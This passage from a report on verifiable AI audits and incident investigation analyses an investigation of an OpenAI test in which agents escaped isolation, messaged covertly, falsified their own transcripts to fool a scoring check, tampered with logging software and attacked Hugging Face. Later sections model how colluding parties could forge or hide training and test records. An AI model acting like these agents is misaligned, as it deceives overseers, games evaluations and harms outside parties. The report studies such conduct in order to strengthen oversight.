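| Attestable Audits | Developer | Auditor and regulator | The hardware's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Developer | Developer and whoever checks the proofs | The cryptography and the checking software |
| IMMACULATE | Developer | Developer, once the auditor asks | The auditor, and Intel in the prototype |

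In a zero-knowledge scheme, the developer runs the model, so it must see the questions. An evaluator can therefore use a secret question only once, because it must then assume that the developer has kept a copy. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer, which is a strong reason to use one for dangerous-capability tests even though it requires trusting the hardware manufacturer.

A secret test also makes the result hard for readers to interpret. South and colleagues note that a developer could prove its score on a private benchmark, but that the score alone would be uninformative because the questions might be trivial. If the developer commits to the benchmark, it can at least show that one model did better than another on the same questions. Supporting a safety claim requires someone independent to read the questions.

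Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the originals. Readers can trust a redacted transcript more if the developer has to commit to the original before it knows who will ask to see it. If each message has its own hash in a Merkle tree, the developer can black out a customer's name or a dangerous recipe and still prove that the rest is unchanged. The auditor should be able to see the redacted text, or the developer could hide the model's worst answers. Once evaluators retire a test, they could also publish its harmless questions and their transcripts in full, but they would then have to write new questions because developers could train on the old ones.

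## Investigating incidents from records the developer supplies

A developer can register a test plan before the first run, but it can't register an incident in advance, so investigators have to work from whatever records survive, and the developer usually holds them. The most detailed public example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one stated weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 of them did so, mostly to look for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, largely hoping to learn how the scoring program worked.

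This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI without direct access to its infrastructure, so they could examine only the data OpenAI gave them.

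### Who chose the data

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 agent transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked these first roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in.

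On a second visit, the investigators checked how much of the attack this set covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, and 15 of them concerned the attack. For only three of those 15 could they find the agent who wrote the message among the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts the investigators had been studying held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

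For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought the total with the earlier set to about 1,300. An outsider can judge a rule like this without seeing the data. A search for known steps of a break-in mainly finds what the developer already believes happened.

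The larger set changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators did not know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they could not piece together the large joint projects on the board. A report written after the planned two days would have included neither. OpenAI deserves some credit because it helped measure the gap in its first selection and then supplied most of what was missing.

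### What a sample of 100 messages can show

The investigators tested the final set the same way. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between July 7 and 13, leaving out files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for a random sample of this size.

| Result | Messages out of 100 | Plausible share of all such messages |
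|---|---|---|
| The search found the exact action | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| The search found at least the agent responsible | 99 | 95% to nearly 100% |

One message had no identifiable author. For the other six, the search found the likely agent but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's software environment had erased part of it. The appendix's category counts for these six add up to seven, so it may count one message twice, which would hardly affect the ranges.

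Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The sample is stronger evidence for "over 95%" than for "well over 95%". If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time, but if they had written 3%, this would happen about 20% of the time.

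A sample this small is also unlikely to reveal a few missing transcripts. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files. If OpenAI had left out one agent that wrote 63 of them, slightly more than the average, the sample would have had about a 10% chance of including any of that agent's messages. A developer would therefore probably be able to hide one damaging transcript, as it would one false interval in a long training run.

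A more basic limit is that OpenAI supplied both of the records the test compares, the transcripts and the message board. Someone who removed an agent's messages as well as its transcript would leave no mismatch to find.

Investigators could avoid this by starting from a record that the developer does not control. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator could sample 100 actions from that list, which OpenAI could not have edited, and ask OpenAI for the transcript behind each one. Some would be hard to trace because agents routed part of their traffic through other companies' machines.

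### What the investigators took on trust

The investigators checked some of OpenAI's claims against data and took the company's word for others. OpenAI's attestations were the company's own statements, not backed by secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

| Claim | What the investigators could check | What rested on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13 | Transcripts and Hugging Face's own report agree | Very little |
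| The transcripts cover most of the board's activity | Traced 100 random messages | The completeness of the board's records |
| The store's other 18.8 million entries held no deliberate messages | Examined them together with an OpenAI researcher | Access to those entries |
| The order of events is right | Worked out times from clues in the transcripts | The correct times for 20 actions, used as a check |
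| Nobody had redacted the transcripts | Noticed no sign of redaction | OpenAI's statement |
| No critical steps are missing between June 26 and July 6 | Saw one transcript from before July 6 | OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI never intended to release the main model | Could not run the model | OpenAI's statement |

The first claim is the best supported because the victim kept its own records. A missing field, the times of individual actions, created a lot of work. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct these times, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method by hiding known times and trying to recover them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the tested times came disproportionately from stretches where known times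 were plentiful. The estimates are accurate enough for a history of the attack, but a court might need better ones if the case depended on who knew something first.

OpenAI could not use its right of redaction to hide the general scope and terms of the work, but it cut the number of verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning from more than 100 in the private version to 30. As a safeguard, the investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They would have had to change that statement if OpenAI had insisted on an important cut that the text could not mention. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they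 stand by their conclusions.

### Transcripts that the agents altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, the agents falsified records of commands or results. They did so to deceive a scoring program that they believed would check the transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. But their automated search missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, and a skilful alteration might leave no trace, so the true number of alterations is probably higher.

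The agents had less success in erasing what they had already done. Some edited or deleted log files they could access, but this didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators used, which a separate system wrote. However, that system recorded results from software the agents could also access, and some agents learned to interfere with that software, so the transcripts included false results.

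As with other false entries, hash chains and witnesses don't help. The audited system must be unable to write its own record, both where the record is created and where the developer stores it. A developer could record commands and results from outside the machine that the agent might take over, and send them to storage for which the agent has no password. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the agent's harness worked on this principle. A cruder second record is also useful, because if the transcript lists a pause when the network log lists an upload, one of them is wrong.

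Investigators also need a copy of the evidence made before a suspect can reach it. According to OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the software store. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, so the agents could have edited old messages in the last day before the copy. Wijk and colleagues think edits are unlikely to have materially changed the board, but they cannot rule it out.

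Altered transcripts also create a problem for judges, because a developer faced with an incriminating entry could say that one of its agents had invented it. One possible solution, based on the rule for stolen signing keys, is to hold the developer responsible for everything in its log until it reports that an agent has compromised the log.

### AI models as investigators

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked samples by hand where they could, but say that in practice they had to defer substantially to the model.

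GPT-5.6 Sol made ordinary mistakes. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model was itself a suspect, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have caught one.

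These weaknesses matter less when the model flags a record as falsified, because a person can check that entry. A person can also check the 93 traced messages, since each match points to one action. But confirming that the model missed nothing would require rereading everything, and the first search for deception missed the falsified results entirely. So the evidence that agents altered some records is strong, but the evidence that none of them managed to erase their history is weaker.

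An analyst model from another developer would be less likely to share the tendencies of the model under investigation, but OpenAI would have to let a rival's model read its transcripts. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that, though the model might be worse at interpreting the transcripts. The investigators say they could not have done work on this scale in the time available without AI.

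### OpenAI's account and METR's proposal

OpenAI and the outside investigators each published a report on August 26. The two reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and both relied on OpenAI's records. An error in those records could therefore appear in both reports. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

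The investigators did correct early accounts, including The Decoder's, which said the agents broke in to steal answers to the test. An AI model classified the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scoring program and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, guarding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

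OpenAI's statements cover several matters outside the investigation. Its Black Hat presentation described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess whether such remedies would work.

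METR had made a more ambitious proposal soon after the attack became public. According to The Decoder's summary, it wants developers to log all such incidents and independent researchers to lead, or at least review, an in-depth investigation of the worst. The researchers would examine how the misbehaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies address its cause. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

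| What METR proposed | What the Hugging Face investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had shut the main model away from its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; how the behaviour arose was out of scope |
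| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

The investigation therefore established fairly well what the agents did, but not why training had produced agents that would do it. Searching the training data and retraining without parts of it would require the same records as re-executing a training run. If a developer discards those records after training, finding the root cause becomes much harder, even if the developer keeps every transcript of the incident.

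### Whose configuration failed

Several organisations had supplied parts of the test in which the attack began. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol for a hacking test, and had given all the agents one software store that did not keep users apart. Some agents later worked from a rented machine at the cloud company Modal. They got in through a weakness in a customer's set-up, and Wijk and colleagues note that they did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure.

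Each of these statements assigns some responsibility and depends on a record of who configured what. Without the record for the rented machine, for example, people might reasonably have blamed Modal.

The same question becomes harder when a developer hires an outside evaluator to run a dangerous-capability test. Suppose an agent escapes the evaluator's test environment and damages another company's server. The evaluator says the developer asked for internet access, but the developer says it asked for a sealed environment. If neither can prove its version, the judge has the same problem as with the conflicting chip-hour records.

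Both companies could avoid this by signing a configuration record before the test starts, with:

- the network connections that the agent may use
- the systems that it may attack
- the safeguards that are switched off, and who asked for that
- the accounts that can change these settings
- the person who must stop the test if something goes wrong

The developer and the evaluator would also sign every later change. If the signed record specifies "no internet access" and the evaluator's signed change at 14:00 opens a connection, the judge can hold the evaluator responsible. If someone opened it through an administrator account that both companies shared, the log shows when it was opened but not who opened it. Separate accounts cost almost nothing and would settle many such disputes.

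A signed configuration can also be false. Both companies might sign "no internet access" in good faith when the agent can reach the internet through a shared software store, as it could through OpenAI's. The evaluator should therefore test the block on internet access before the run and log the result. If the test was reasonable and the agent still found an unknown flaw, neither company has necessarily broken the agreement, and the judge should be able to say so.

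### When a developer must report

Incident-reporting laws specify when a developer must tell a government about an event, but they cover the records behind the report in much less detail. The table lists the main duties for developers of the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025 |
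| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain deception of the developer by a model | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
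| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Keeping records | Five years for the unredacted text of published safety documents; no specific rule for raw incident logs | No specific rule for raw incident logs | Five years for incident documentation, under the voluntary code |

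It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met California's reporting trigger. There were no reported injuries. A model's deception counts only if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified records, but mostly to fool a scoring program they had imagined. The EU's voluntary code is easier to apply because it sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

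The deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Logs can disappear during such a delay, since systems routinely delete old data and nobody yet knows to keep it.

Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring developers to keep the full log of every dangerous-capability test for a fixed period, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If a transcript has five million tokens of about four bytes each, 50,000 transcripts take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

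### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

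The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

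No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, which were not necessarily cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. The state wants court-ordered changes to practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be up to $200,000 per defendant. It could count them differently, but the order to change practices and the claim on profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

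If the complaint is accurate, three researchers who agreed to redaction saw far more of the evidence than a state with a subpoena did. Their report cannot replace the missing evidence, because a judge would have to trust their reading of transcripts the court has not seen. The court could order OpenAI to produce the 1,300 transcripts, but it would then need to confirm that they were the same ones the researchers received. Future investigators could make that possible by publishing a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset on the day they receive it.

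## What each combination of colluding parties can hide or fabricate

What a developer can hide or fabricate depends on who colludes with it. In a hypothetical case, a developer declares that a training run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations when it used 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the run appears to fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. The developer also omits one failed safety test from its report.

The developer rents its chips from a separate compute provider. A logging vendor keeps the records, which an outside auditor checks, and publishes a signed root every hour. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation in the earlier examples, the true run took about 83.3 million chip-hours, while the declared run would have taken 55.6 million. The developer therefore has to hide or explain away nearly 28 million chip-hours.

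### The developer alone

The developer writes its own training log, so it can stop the log two-thirds of the way through the run while training continues. The model saved at that point did take 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so if the developer presents it as the finished model, every declared interval will replay correctly. An auditor might notice that the step size had not yet fallen as it usually does near the end of training, but that would only suggest that the log is incomplete. To catch the substitution, the auditor has to compare the hash of the presented model with the hash of the model that customers use.

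The provider's accurate bill of 83.3 million chip-hours doesn't contradict the declaration either, because the developer can claim that its chips reached only 27% utilisation. An auditor who replays and times a few intervals on the same kind of chips would find that the declared work takes about a third less time than the developer claims.

If the developer instead declares 55.6 million chip-hours, its figure conflicts with the bill, and the judge can't tell whom to blame, which is called the Whodunit problem. In the remedy that Künnemann and colleagues found, the first party signs the value it sends, and the second party must forward that signature to the judge. They used software to confirm that the judge can then safely blame the first party for any mismatch. In the invented case, the developer would sign a usage statement every week, and the provider would keep it. If the signed statements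 add up to 83.3 million chip-hours, the provider can prove that the developer's declaration is false without the judge having to trust the provider.

The failed test is easier to hide. If the developer ran it without logging the start, no outsider has any record of it. If the developer did log the start, it cannot remove the entry without the vendor's help, but it can claim the run crashed.

### The developer and the logging vendor

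With the vendor's help, the developer can also remove the entry if they act before the next hourly root. A short question-and-answer test can take half an hour, which leaves time to see the result and delete the entry. To prevent this, a rule could bar any test from starting until an outsider holds a root that covers its start entry. Without a quorum of witnesses, the vendor could also show different logs to different readers.

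*Fides* (Maiyya, Cho and colleagues, 2020) avoids depending on a single log keeper by spreading a database over several servers, none of which the users have to trust. Every server keeps a full copy of the log, and the servers involved in each entry sign it jointly. An auditor collects all the copies and can recover the true history as long as one server is honest. If the provider and the auditor each kept a copy of the AI log, perhaps with the contents encrypted, the developer and the vendor could no longer erase a test from the record.

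The vendor can do little about the chip-hours. It can discard the usage statements the provider submits, but the provider still has the originals signed by the developer.

### The developer and the compute provider

The chip-hours are much easier to hide when the provider helps. The two companies sign usage statements for 55.6 million chip-hours, the provider issues a matching bill, and the honest vendor stores both, so all the signed records agree.

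They still have to account for what the chips were doing. At the 100,000-chip site in the earlier ledger, the hidden work is about 3.2% of a year's capacity. By the same arithmetic, an auditor would have a 95% chance of noticing a gap that size if the ledger's typical error were at most 0.7% of capacity. The provider can avoid the gap by reporting the chips as idle or charging the time to another customer.

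*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) addresses a similar problem in finance, where a company proves how much it owes its customers. In its scheme, nobody can change an honest customer's balance without that customer's signature. If every customer of a data centre signed for the chip-hours it used, the provider could not attribute the hidden work to an honest customer. The provider could still invent a customer or recruit one to the coalition. An invented customer needs a contract and a source of money, and the auditor can ask to see both.

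If a gap appears, it justifies an inquiry but does not prove that either company lied. The honest vendor limits what the companies can hide about the safety test, because it will not delete a start entry for them.

### The developer and the auditor

A colluding auditor can issue a clean report without checking anything, or tell the developer in advance which records it will request. It cannot alter the provider's statements or the vendor's log, so the provider can still prove that the developer declared false chip-hours, if it learns what was declared and chooses to object.

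Specific wording in an audit report makes it easier to prove that the auditor made a false claim. "We found no material problems" is hard to refute, but if the auditor signs the statement "interval 412 replays exactly", a second auditor can replay that interval and show if the statement is false. Audit rules should therefore require the auditor to sign a list of checks and their results, and require the developer to keep the data needed to repeat them.

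An auditor can also lie about what it examined. *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between AI agents, describes a verifier that gives a verdict consistent with the outcome but misstates which evidence it consulted. In the invented case, the auditor might claim to have read the raw job logs when it had read only the developer's summary. *RAILS* acknowledges that a single instance of collusion over a small transaction can go undetected, and relies on patterns across many transactions to reveal it. Rotating the verifiers makes it harder for the same parties to keep colluding. Large training runs are much rarer than small transactions, so a pattern among their auditors could take years to appear.

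### The auditor and the vendor against an honest developer

Suppose the developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reported every test. The auditor claims to have seen a log showing 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and a failed test that the developer didn't report. The vendor confirms this, adds a fake entry for the failed test, and discards some of the developer's real entries so that other tests appear to be missing.

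The auditor's word alone should not be enough to convict a developer. A lying auditor can make the same statement about an honest developer that an honest auditor would make about a guilty one, so any rule that convicts on that statement alone would convict both developers. The vendor's support adds little, because a colluding vendor would also support a false accusation.

The judge should instead ask for records that the developer signed, because the vendor can write an entry in the developer's name but cannot produce the developer's signature. Receipts and witnesses protect the developer against the discarded entries, as long as the developer keeps its own copies of the receipts out of the vendor's reach. In *Fides*, servers similarly store every signed client message, so that a client who sends a bad request cannot later blame the server.

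Designers can overlook false accusations when they concentrate on catching the powerful party. The Accountable Algorithms protocol lets an authority, such as a tax office, process people's returns under a secret policy while each person checks that the office did so correctly. The original analysis covered only whether the office could be held to account. Later work showed that any taxpayer could falsely accuse the office. Künnemann and colleagues repaired the protocol by having the taxpayer sign a commitment to the information submitted and the office sign the result. The taxpayer can then no longer claim to have submitted something else, and the office cannot deny what it sent back. Automated checking of this version took about two hours and confirmed that a judge could hold both sides accountable.

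The repair still lets the office stall by posting an invalid proof. If the log is unusable, the judge also needs another way to check whether the result was correct. In an AI audit, this would mean appointing someone with enough chips to repeat the disputed computation.

A signature must cover everything the signer agreed to. In a first draft of the hospital example, the chief of medicine's approval identified the doctor's request only by a random number. The checking software found that a corrupt doctor could later sign a different request with the same number, and the log would wrongly show that the chief had approved it. The corrected version puts the whole request inside the approval. Likewise, a developer that signs only "job 4471 approved" could be blamed for a different job later given that number, so it should sign the hash of the code, data and settings.

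When two parties handle the same item, their signatures can help show which one is at fault. In the Debian system that Hof and Carle studied, maintainers sign the source code and a central archive builds the program from it. If rebuilding the source gives a different program, the archive is at fault. If the signed source contains a back door, the maintainer is at fault, unless the archive accepted a signature from someone it had not authorised. If training is repeatable, a developer that signs its training code could use the same test to show that a provider ran something else.

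The auditor should have to sign its accusation and attach its evidence. If someone then refutes a specific claim, the signed accusation becomes evidence against the auditor. This does not undo the damage to an honest developer's reputation, but it makes framing a developer riskier for the auditor.

### When someone else has the developer's key

These protections assume that only the developer can use its signing key. If the auditor and the vendor steal the key, they can sign a false log of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The judge then has two contradictory documents signed with the developer's key. This is normally the strongest kind of evidence, so the judge may convict an honest company.

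The formal no-false-accusation guarantee doesn't cover this situation, because it protects an honest developer only while its key stays secret. In the model that Künnemann and colleagues use, an attacker who takes over a party learns its keys and can sign on its behalf. The party then counts as dishonest, so a judge who convicts it has not broken the guarantee.

A vendor that already holds the key, for example because it runs a service that signs records for its customers, can forge records without stealing it. A judge who knows about this arrangement can conclude from a false signed record only that the developer or the vendor cheated. The developer therefore remains under suspicion even if it is honest, and it can blame the vendor if it did cheat.

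Reporting a stolen key helps only if someone who receives the report acts on it. Künnemann and colleagues also examined the system that tells web browsers whether a site's certificate is still valid. They could show that a site's key had not leaked before a given time, but only if the site revoked its certificate after any leak and the service reporting revocations was honest. When they allowed that service to cheat, their software took 12 seconds to find an attack in which the service reported a revoked certificate as valid. In an AI audit, a vendor that keeps the list of stolen keys could similarly ignore the developer's report, so the developer should also send it to the witnesses.

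Several precautions would limit the damage from a stolen key:

- The developer keeps the key in its own hardware and requires two employees to approve each signature.
- A signature counts only if it appears in a witnessed log within a day, so a thief who takes the key in June cannot create a document dated March.
- The developer checks that log daily for signatures it did not make.
- The public list of valid keys marks old ones as expired instead of deleting them, as in Hof and Carle's design, so that judges can still check old signatures.

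An honest compute provider gives the developer another defence. The forged log describes a run of 83.3 million chip-hours, but the provider has signed statements for only 55.6 million. A judge should check whether the provider's statements cover the logged chip-hours, rather than convict anyone on signatures alone.

### All of them together

If the provider, vendor and auditor all collude with the developer, they can produce a complete and consistent false history. The provider bills for 55.6 million chip-hours, the vendor never records the failed test, and the auditor replays genuine intervals from the first two-thirds of the run. A judge sees the same documents that an honest run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced, and witnesses can confirm only that the false log has never changed.

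The colluding parties need to agree early. A vendor that joins after the failed test is under a witnessed root cannot remove the entry. If the provider joins halfway through the run, the auditor may already hold some of the provider's true usage statements.

The table assumes that the vendor publishes hourly roots, the developer signs weekly usage statements, and every party outside the coalition is honest.

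| Coalition | What it can hide | What it can fabricate | Evidence that survives | Who can prove what to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | A test it never logged; the last third of training, if nobody checks the deployed model | Its own training log; a claim of low utilisation | Signed usage statements; the vendor's log | The provider can prove that the developer understated its chip-hours |
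| Developer and vendor | Also a test logged since the last root | Recent log entries; a second log, if there are no witnesses | The provider's copies; roots held by outsiders | The provider can still prove the chip-hours; anyone with two conflicting roots can convict the vendor |
| Developer and provider | The extra chip-hours; an unlogged test | Matching bills and usage statements | Existing log entries; the site's capacity and energy use | The auditor can show a gap, but usually cannot prove who lied |
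| Developer and auditor | Anything that only the auditor would have checked | A clean report; a false account of the checks | The provider's and vendor's records | The provider can prove the chip-hours; a second auditor can disprove specific checks |
| Auditor and vendor, against an honest developer | Recent entries that would clear the developer | Unsigned entries; an accusation; with a stolen key, signed records too | The developer's receipts; the provider's statements | The developer can rebut the charge with these records; with a stolen key, it depends on the provider |
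| All four | The extra chip-hours and the failed test | A complete, consistent set of records | Physical traces; outsiders' records; what employees know | Nobody, from the official records alone |

### How many parties have to be honest

Audit schemes make three kinds of trust assumption. Some need one named party to be honest, such as the manufacturer whose chip signs an attestation. Others need at least one of several parties to be honest. The rest, such as a log with witnesses, need enough honest parties out of many.

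Suppose that each party has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The table shows how often each assumption would fail.

| Assumption | How it fails | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure if one owner controls them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named party is honest | That party is corrupt | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five parties is honest | All five are corrupt | 0.001% | 10% |
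| No more than two of seven witnesses are corrupt | Three or more are corrupt | 2.6% | 10% |

A design that needs only one honest party, whichever one it is, is suited to detecting misconduct but usually cannot keep a system running. Maiyya and colleagues note that systems that keep working correctly despite dishonest servers can tolerate dishonesty in at most a third of their servers. *Fides* can detect misconduct even when all but one server is dishonest, and the honest server can change over time.

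The honest party must also have access to the evidence and a judge who will examine it. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking AI models that run on strangers' computers, provides both. If other verifiers agree on a false result, one honest verifier can submit a short mathematical proof that the result breaks the model's rules, so the others cannot outvote it. To prevent the scheduler from leaving out the honest verifier, the design assigns verifiers using public randomness, and anyone can recompute the assignments. Auditors who settle a dispute by repeating one training interval make the same kind of assumption about the honest party.

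The last column of the table shows why a group of auditors should count as one if its members answer to the same person or can lose their keys to the same attacker, however many companies it includes. Five auditors with one parent company offer no more protection than a single auditor. The same is true if one government can order all five to sign and keep quiet about it.

Shared tools can have a similar effect even without a common owner. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models panels of auditors that check AI agents while running on the same underlying system. Beyond a certain point, adding auditors hardly reduces the chance that they all miss a fault.

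Suppose each auditor misses a fault 20% of the time, and half of these misses come from a flaw that affects every auditor at once. Ten such auditors would all miss the fault about 10% of the time, while two fully independent auditors with the same miss rate would both miss it only 4% of the time. The paper treats full independence as an ideal, however. It also concludes that secret collusion between an agent and its auditor is detectable only if the two share no vendor or tool.

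### A computation that anyone can check

In secure multiparty computation, several servers calculate a result from private inputs that no single server can see. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) adds a public check that lets anyone with the record of the computation confirm that the result is correct, even if they took no part in it and every server is corrupt.

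Suppose the developer in the invented case had split its run among three compute providers, which used 30, 30 and 23.3 million chip-hours. The providers want to give a regulator the total without revealing their own figures. The first provider splits its 30 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 30, such as 12, 45 and −27, and sends one to each of three servers. The others do the same. Each server adds up the numbers it received, and the three sums add up to 83.3, without any server learning any provider's figure.

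To make this auditable, each provider also publishes a commitment to its figure. The servers must then prove that the total follows from the committed figures. In the 2014 version, the person checking examines the whole record of the computation. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a short proof instead. In a test auction with 125 bidders and 32 servers, the whole computation took four minutes, including about 20 seconds to produce the proof. Checking the proof took about 50 milliseconds. The public check added about 10% overhead to the ordinary protocol.

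If all three servers collude, they can combine 12, 45 and −27 and read the first provider's figure. They can also refuse to finish, but they cannot get a wrong total past someone who checks the proof. When too many servers are corrupt, an ordinary protocol can no longer guarantee secrecy or a correct result, while an auditable one loses only secrecy, which Kanjalkar and colleagues describe as graceful degradation.

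*Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) deals with servers that refuse to finish. In its protocol, a chosen number of servers, the threshold, can together reconstruct the secret values. If the threshold is six out of nine, the computation can continue even if three servers misbehave, but six corrupt servers can read the inputs. Lowering the threshold to five lets the computation survive a fourth bad server, but then five corrupt servers can read the inputs. If enough servers misbehave to stop the computation, the public record identifies at least as many culprits as it took to stop it, which is four when the threshold is six.

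The short proofs require trust in a one-time set-up that uses secret random numbers, because anyone who knew all of those numbers could forge a proof. Many people can contribute to the set-up, in which case at least one of them has to be honest and destroy their share of the numbers.

A total can be computed correctly from false inputs. Kanjalkar and colleagues define the guarantee as applying the correct function to the specified inputs. The survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) similarly says the auditor checks that the stated inputs produce the stated output. If the three providers commit to 20, 20 and 15.6 million chip-hours, honest servers can give the regulator a valid proof that the total is 55.6 million, even if some of those figures are false.

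The servers could also be required to check that both the developer and the provider had signed each figure. This would stop a provider from lying alone, but the two could still lie together. Multiparty computation is therefore useful for combining confidential records that someone has already tested, and it prevents the servers from falsifying the result.

### What a full coalition does not control

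Some traces of the run remain outside the coalition's records. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw about 1 kilowatt, the hidden work used nearly 28 million kilowatt-hours. Sensors that inspectors control may detect this power use, and the electricity company will have billed for it. On 20,000 chips, the true run would also have lasted about 174 days, compared with 116 for the declared one.

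Other outsiders keep records for their own purposes. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the developer owed the provider about $167 million, but the false bill is for $111 million. A bank may have a record of the $56 million difference. The coalition can claim that this money paid for another service, but it then has to invent that service and make its tax returns match.

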